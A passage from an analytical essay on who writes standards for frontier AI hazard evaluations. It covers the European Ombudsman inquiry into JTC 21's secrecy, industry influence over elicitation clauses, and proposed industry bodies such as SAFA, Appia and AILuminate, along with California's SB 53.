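Both sides could also be right, because a headcount doesn't measure work. Suppose 55 of a committee's experts come from outside industry and each work two hours a week, while 45 come from industry and each work eight. Industry would have a minority of the seats but do more than three-quarters of the work (360 of 470 hours a week). Nobody has published figures on hours for JTC 21. Such figures would matter most for a small drafting group like the one CEN and CENELEC set up in October 2025.

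### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

The dispute began with questions that Corporate Europe Observatory sent the Commission in December 2024. In its answers of 8 January 2025, the European Commission (2025) said that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations write or how they write it, and that it could only review the finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. The group had also asked whether it was risky to let private bodies write standards on fundamental rights, which the group said harmonised standards had never explicitly addressed. The Commission replied that this might appear to be a new challenge and that the drafting needed to address it properly.

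In May 2025 the group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one JTC 21 working group. The Commission replied in August that it had no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive agendas or minutes directly. The group also complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It argued that standards with legal force should follow rule-of-law principles, and it wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. Such rules would make affiliations, minutes and working documents public and require a balance of interests.

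European Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions about its monitoring of the standards work, the secrecy of the process and the range of people involved. In one, she asked how the Commission could disclaim responsibility when the Court of Justice, in *James Elliott Construction*, had required it to subject such work to "detailed monitoring". She also asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their employers.

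The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants receive JTC 21's minutes, but that the public can't have them "for both personal data protection and copyright reasons". Neither reason justifies complete secrecy. JTC 21 could remove the names and leave the employers, or publish only the number of experts from each sector. Copyright protects the wording of the minutes, but anyone may report the facts in them, such as which clause the group rejected.

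In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail, and reported that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier. The problems they found included the level of detail in the technical requirements. But the Commission maintained that it was up to the standards organisations to decide the technical content.

The Commission now relied on other arguments for secrecy. It said it had held no documents on the membership or the ongoing work when the group asked for them, although it also said that five officials in one unit can open JTC 21's folders on the online platform. According to the Commission, the platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

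The Commission rejected the rules for expert groups because those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good objection to the declaration requirement, but it does not apply to publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody.

In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, credited the Commission with efforts to make the process inclusive but said important issues remained, above all transparency. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards organisations.

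The outcome came on 27 November, when the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to act on the conduct of the standards organisations (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can't force the Commission to comply, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her authority.

The Commission could use its standardisation requests to require disclosure of who takes part. The current request for high-risk systems already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have ensured appropriate representation. The Commission has not yet requested standards for frontier models, so it could make publication of the experts' employers a condition of that request. CEN and CENELEC could decline the request, but the Commission might then adopt common specifications instead.

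### Public.Resource.Org and free access

The Commission's argument about secrecy depends partly on a March 2024 judgment of the Court of Justice. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on subjects such as toy safety, and the Commission had refused in order to protect commercial interests. The Court ruled for the groups because these standards form part of EU law through their legal effects, and the rule of law requires free access to the law. The public interest in disclosure therefore outweighed the commercial interests.

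The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once the Official Journal has cited them. Before then they have no legal effect, so it does not yet consider them law, nor the minutes and experts' contributions behind them. As Anjinho pointed out, the Court had not ruled on whether the public interest could require access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants, so it would take another case to settle that question.

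At present, access to a European Standard requested for the AI Act depends on how far it has got:

| Stage | Who can read the text |
|---|---|
| Drafting | JTC 21's experts, the national bodies and some Commission officials |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body |
| Publication | Anyone who buys it |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Anyone, with a right to free access |

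Members of the public can find out very little about a standard during drafting. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body. Most outside evaluators get their first chance to notice that a test is too easy at the enquiry. Under the October 2025 measures, that might be too late to change the first edition.

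EN 18286 has already reached the last row. Access may widen further if the Parliament and Council adopt the Commission's October 2026 proposal on standards. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* reports that about 3,650 harmonised standards would become free on dedicated websites. Standards organisations often sell these documents, so they would need other income to fund part of their work. According to The Brussels Times, the proposal would also add duties on transparency and participation by civil society, academia and public authorities.

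The judgment creates a difficulty for the restricted annexes discussed for weapons-relevant tests. If a cited standard is law, its annexes presumably are too, and the public has a claim to read them. The Commission could refuse on grounds of public security, which EU rules on access to documents protect more strictly than commercial interests. But in *Heinrich* (2009), the Court of Justice held that an unpublished list of items banned from hand luggage could not bind airline passengers. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the comparison isn't exact, but the ruling is another reason to leave the test questions with laboratories instead of putting them in the standard.

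### Capture and empty standards

Very few people have run a frontier hazard evaluation, and most of them work for developers or government institutes. The Code of Practice covers the case where a company looks for qualified outside evaluators and finds none. Government institutes can't fill every delegation to SC 42, because far more countries take part in it than have an institute in the international network.

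Corporate Europe Observatory regards the companies' role as capture, meaning that they bend the rules to suit themselves. The Commission answers that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It is right about the need for expertise, but its argument about users is weaker for hazard tests, because the AI Office would also rely on the results, as would people who never use the model but could be harmed by it.

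The presence of company experts makes capture possible but doesn't prove it. Proof would require showing that the text came out weaker because of them, and how likely this is depends on the clause. A developer gains nothing from a wrong formula for a confidence interval, so its statistician is probably as trustworthy on that as anyone else. But it does have a stake in the rules on elicitation. Suppose a company's expert says that evaluators can't usefully retrain a model within six weeks. She may be right, but if the committee believes her, her employer saves a lot of money and its model gets a lower score. Members who have never tried such retraining can't judge whether to believe her.

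Removing her wouldn't solve this, because without anyone who has run such tests, the committee would probably write that evaluators must use "appropriate methods", a phrase that nearly any developer could satisfy. Developers would benefit from such a vague clause just as they would from one written to suit them. Exclusion might also encourage them to put their effort into their own industry bodies.

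The committee needs somebody who has retrained models for hazard tests and doesn't work for a developer. METR, SecureBio or the British institute could plausibly supply one. Britain's standards body belongs to CEN and CENELEC, so it could appoint the institute's staff to JTC 21. Funding a handful of such people would cost little compared with the evaluations. An expert from a second developer would also help, since rivals have some reason to expose each other's excuses, though they may share an interest in cheap tests.

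Company experts could then draft and comment on everything, while people without a financial stake had the final say on the clauses about elicitation and thresholds. ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC rules don't divide the work this way, but committee leaders could come close by choosing who drafts each clause.

This is also the best argument for making the records public. If JTC 21 published each proposed change with the proposer's employer and the group's response, outsiders could see whether companies had repeatedly weakened the elicitation clause and what reasons they gave. Under the current code of conduct, participants may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that isn't in the official minutes. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because a company's expert may speak more freely about a failed test if her comments stay private. Those conversations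 would remain private even if the written proposals were published.

A requirement for competent evaluators could also conflict with the checklist the Commission uses to assess harmonised standards. Under the checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A strict reading would rule out clauses on the evaluation team's skills or computing budget, two of the things that most affect a hazard evaluation. The Commission evidently doesn't always read it strictly, since EN 18286 consists of requirements for an organisation, but JTC 21 would be wise to ask the Commission whether such a clause would be accepted before drafting it.

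### American and European aims

Governments also want to shape these documents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told American officials to use their position in standards bodies to promote approaches that encourage innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The NIST centre that tests frontier models is also tasked with helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. It employs some of the most experienced hazard evaluators in any government, so other countries may find it hard to tell its technical advice from trade policy.

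The EU also wants to lead in setting standards. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice* reports that Stéphane Séjourné, a Commission executive vice-president, believes whoever sets standards shapes the technologies and markets of the future. He wants Europe to keep setting them rather than follow standards that others design, and links this to competitiveness, technological sovereignty and economic security. The October proposal would create an expert centre for "strategic steering" and strengthen EU coordination in international standards work. The Commission has also said it wants the EU to lead the world in safe AI through rules based on human rights and fundamental values.

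The EU and the United States have different means of influencing SC 42. Just over a quarter of the votes can defeat a full standard. The EU's 27 member states don't have to vote together, but if enough of them did, they could block a text that the United States supported. The United States has only one vote, so it has to rely more on early drafts and experts. This may be the stronger position on frontier hazards, because countries that reject a test still need experts to write a better one.

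## Evaluation standards written outside the formal bodies

A government or company that doesn't want to wait for SC 42, or expects other countries to vote its ideas down, can write its own document and call it a standard, because nobody controls the word. STREAM, for example, has "standard" in its full name. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies in a White House accord on AI promised "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027. These seem to be rules that each company sets for itself.

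Other documents are too general to use as test standards. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes the Dumfries House Principles, which the King presented to leading AI companies in December. One principle is that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but an evaluator couldn't use it to decide how many attempts to give a model on a cyber range.

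An agreement between rival laboratories could be as detailed as any ISO document, and several companies would use it repeatedly. But if only laboratories took part, it would not be consensus in the formal sense, because regulators, smaller competitors and the people at risk would have had no chance to oppose it.

A new body could still earn recognition. In the United States, ANSI accredits organisations that write standards, and its usual test of balance for safety standards is that no single interest group has more than a third of the seats. A committee of three AI developers would fail this test, but one with equal numbers of developers, government evaluators and independent scientists might pass.

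### AISI's plan for best practice

On 12 October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which it describes as its view of the challenges facing frontier developers, the technical practices they need most urgently, and how the institute will work with industry and others to develop those practices. By this description, the document is at least partly a plan for guidance that AISI and its partners have yet to write, though Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, calls it technical guidance.

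AISI can't make developers act on its results. It also can't make them hand over models, because its pre-release testing depends on voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes how fragile these agreements are. According to earlier reports, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete, and AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The minister has since confirmed that the institute is testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If AISI lost access for long, its advice on testing would soon be out of date.

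The newspaper adds that the agreements allow AISI to contribute to emerging international safety standards. AISI can already take a practice to the international network of institutes, or to SC 42 or JTC 21 through the British standards body. A practice that several laboratories have used for a year makes a better first draft of a standard than one a committee has invented, because the laboratories will have found out which instructions people misread.

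AISI's practices might also become binding without a standards committee adopting them. The British government wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing" on AI, according to The National. If the coalition's members wrote AISI's practices into their own rules, developers would have to follow them.

Government agencies can work quickly when they don't need anyone else's vote. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, five months after NIST held a workshop on the subject.

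### Hassabis's proposal and the FINRA model

The most ambitious industry proposal came on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body led by the United States. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, explain that he based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The brokerage industry funds FINRA, which oversees brokers under the supervision of a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

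Hassabis's body would test the most powerful AI systems before the public could use them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wanted industry to provide most of the money so that the body could attract very good staff and afford the computing power for large tests. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) notes that he left open whether the body would be a partnership with government or a self-regulatory organisation.

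Much of FINRA's power comes from the state, although it looks like an industry policing itself. American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker can't leave over a rule it dislikes and stay in that business. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and FINRA can fine members or put them out of the business by expelling them. An AI developer, by contrast, could leave a voluntary body the week before a test it expected to fail and still release its model.

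The heads of the largest laboratories seem to accept that the body would need real power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all favoured bodies that could certify compliance and limit access to models that are too dangerous. Granting those powers would probably take an act of Congress. All three also wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, whereas in SC 42 the United States has one vote.

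There are good arguments for and against developer funding. Frontier tests are expensive, and CAISSI's budget of about $10 million a year would not pay for many of them. But a body that depends on developers' money has a reason to please them. If it got most of its income from three developers, it might not qualify as an independent evaluator of their models under the EU's Code of Practice. A compulsory levy would help, because a developer could not stop paying after a bad result.

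### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea. Nearly all other details come from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the plan. They said the companies intended to set up the body on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) repeated the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, including the body's provisional name, which appears in her title, but said her outlet had not verified the report.

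A Chinese summary gives the most detail about what the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would do. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the plan is for SAFA to:

- support outside tests of models before release;
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
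- accredit independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the government centre at NIST. The centre already runs tests, but some members thought it lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. SAFA's founders would now write the rules without a regulator, though if these reports are accurate, they had asked for one and SAFA is partly a substitute for it.

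SAFA would also set the criteria for which models need an evaluation, and this may be its most valuable power. If it set the threshold just below its founders' best models, a slightly weaker model that anyone can download would escape testing, even though nobody can withdraw it after release. A much lower threshold would make small companies pay for tests that only large ones can easily afford. The sources expected Meta and many open-source developers to stay out of the first round, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

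The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect (The Straits Times). Zuckerberg objects to the whole idea and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products (ETV Bharat). Open membership and balanced committees would partly answer Cohere's complaint. They wouldn't satisfy Zuckerberg, whose position would also rule out a mandatory ISO test method.

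Nobody has set out what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. It could presumably expel a member or withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The signatories of the White House accord, including all three of SAFA's founders, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. If SAFA starts work in early 2027, these companies will already have chosen their first auditors without SAFA accreditation, and those auditors will have had to settle on their own criteria.

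### Appia, OpenAI's call for standards and AILuminate

OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia is meant to turn international standards and other established frameworks into criteria that outside assessors can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes this as a missing source of trust, since a company that builds on someone else's model could reuse evidence from an earlier assessment.

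This could be useful for a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, whose general language leaves an auditor a lot to interpret. But SC 42 has not published a standard for frontier hazard evaluation, so for the most dangerous capabilities Appia has nothing to translate. It would have to start from less formal material, such as OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations. The playbook calls for disclosure of the system tested, its tools and surrounding software, the elicitation methods, the available resources and the checks on the results. That covers much of what the two laboratories with the cyber range had to keep the same, but OpenAI's summary doesn't mention the scoring rule or the human baseline.

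In September 2026 OpenAI also asked governments to act. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that frontier AI needed national and international standards, and the company asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves (Stan). Neither request included a test that an evaluator could run.

AILuminate, by contrast, is a working test. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers best known for measuring how fast computers run AI, released the first full version in December 2024. The test sends a chat system thousands of prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including indiscriminate weapons, and grades the system from Poor to Excellent by how often it gives an unacceptable answer. MLCommons publishes some prompts for practice and keeps the official test prompts secret, an approach similar to the sealed design for weapons-relevant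 tests.

Most AILuminate grades compare a system with reference models instead of a fixed limit, so MLCommons can keep the scale useful by choosing better reference models as the technology improves. But a good grade then means only that a system did well for its time. AILuminate also tests refusals, not ability, so it has the same limits as the refusal test in the pathogen example.

| Document or body | Who decides | What exists | Who could enforce it |
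|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's best practice | AISI, working with industry and others | A plan from October 2026 | Governments that write it into their rules |
| Hassabis's standards body | Undecided | A proposal from July 2026 | The US government, if Congress gave it the power |
| SAFA | So far, the three companies | OpenAI's confirmation of joint work, and reports from unnamed sources | Unclear |
| Appia's specifications | The foundation | A description of its aims | Customers or regulators that ask for an assessment |
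| OpenAI's call for standards | Governments | Requests to governments | Governments |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | A benchmark with published grades | Customers that make a grade a condition of purchase |

### How California's SB 53 gives such documents legal weight

Five of the six entries in that table depend on someone else to make companies comply, and a California law already does part of this. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes, among other things, how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

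The law doesn't require a developer to adopt any of these, but it does require the developer to follow its own framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether it has. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose SAFA publishes a rule that a developer must give a model at least 50 attempts at each cyber range. A developer copies the rule into its framework but runs only ten attempts. It has broken its own framework, and the attorney general can take it to court, even though legislators never considered the 50-attempt minimum. A more cautious developer writes that it has studied SAFA's rule and prefers its own method. It has probably complied by describing its approach, even if its method is worse.

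In the EU, following a cited standard protects a company, whereas under SB 53 a company takes on risk if it promises to follow a standard and then doesn't. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague, though customers and journalists can read the framework and ask why.

The penalty is also small compared with the cost of frontier testing. In the earlier example, proving statistically that a model couldn't help three criminals attack a hospital would have cost roughly €1.4 million. A developer that had promised such a test could save money by skipping it and paying the penalty for a single violation, if it were willing to accept the bad publicity.

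SB 53 doesn't define "industry-consensus best practices", and there may not be many. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies. All the policies in the original 2024 version used capability thresholds, so having thresholds is a good candidate for consensus, but where to set them and how to test for them are not. Industry reports on testing may not help much, since the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes itself as a snapshot of current practices. If SAFA published a test method that Meta and Cohere openly rejected, a court might reasonably doubt that the method had industry consensus.

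The Californian model may spread. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would adopt the substance of SB 53 and of similar bills in New York and Illinois, and prevent states from making their own rules. If Congress kept the clause on standards, documents from bodies such as SAFA and Appia would have the same standing nationwide as in California. OpenAI would have helped to design both the law and some of the documents it refers to.

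### Preparing material for ISO and CEN, or replacing it

Defenders of these outside bodies can argue that they do the slow part of a formal standard, the writing, in advance. If SAFA or AISI worked out a test method, tried it on real models and corrected it, SC 42 could quickly publish the text as a PAS. Appia's plans depend on the formal bodies because it needs their standards to work from. OpenAI says it takes part in SC 42 alongside its other projects, so its staff could carry a method between them.

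One argument that standards written outside the formal bodies displace formal ones starts from the shortage of experts. A specialist who drafts for SAFA has less time to draft for SC 42. Her employer will probably prefer the body that finishes sooner and gives the employer more influence.

ISO and IEC's rules could then make the displacement official, since they call for committees to cancel or convert projects that would finish too late to be useful. Part 7, on red teaming, has until April 2028 to reach its final ballot. If SAFA launched in early 2027 and published its testing rules within a few months, developers could have been using them for most of a year by that deadline, and a member of SC 42 could reasonably question whether part 7 was still needed.

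A PAS ballot wouldn't necessarily restore the other countries' influence. They could reject SAFA's text, but by then their own companies might be using it, and rejecting it would leave them with no international document. In that situation the outside body has both prepared material for ISO and taken most of the decisions away from it, so the two cases can overlap.

Europe has some protection against this, because only a harmonised standard or common specifications can give a presumption of conformity. But the Commission hasn't requested a standard for frontier models, and developers are offering it an alternative. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September for industry practices that change quickly and develop alongside government oversight. They said such practices could deal with cyber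 risks and prevent a "race to the bottom". The Code of Practice already leaves room for this approach, since signatories must keep up with the state of the art. If it works well, the Commission will have less reason to request a standard.

So far, there is more evidence of preparation by governments than by industry. Part 8 of the ISO/IEC testing series, for example, draws on the government institutes' joint tests and on Singapore's testing kit. The evidence for companies is mostly their own statements of intent. No industry body appears to have offered SC 42 a complete test for a frontier hazard.

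The evidence of displacement is no stronger. Parts 7 and 8 were still on the ISO/IEC work programme in the summer of 2026, and there is no sign that SC 42 has dropped a project because an outside document covered the subject first. This is unsurprising, because AILuminate is the only industry effort with a finished test. SAFA's first testing rules will be better evidence. If the companies let SC 42 change the text, they will have given it a useful draft, but if they allow only a vote for or against, other countries will have little to do except approve it.
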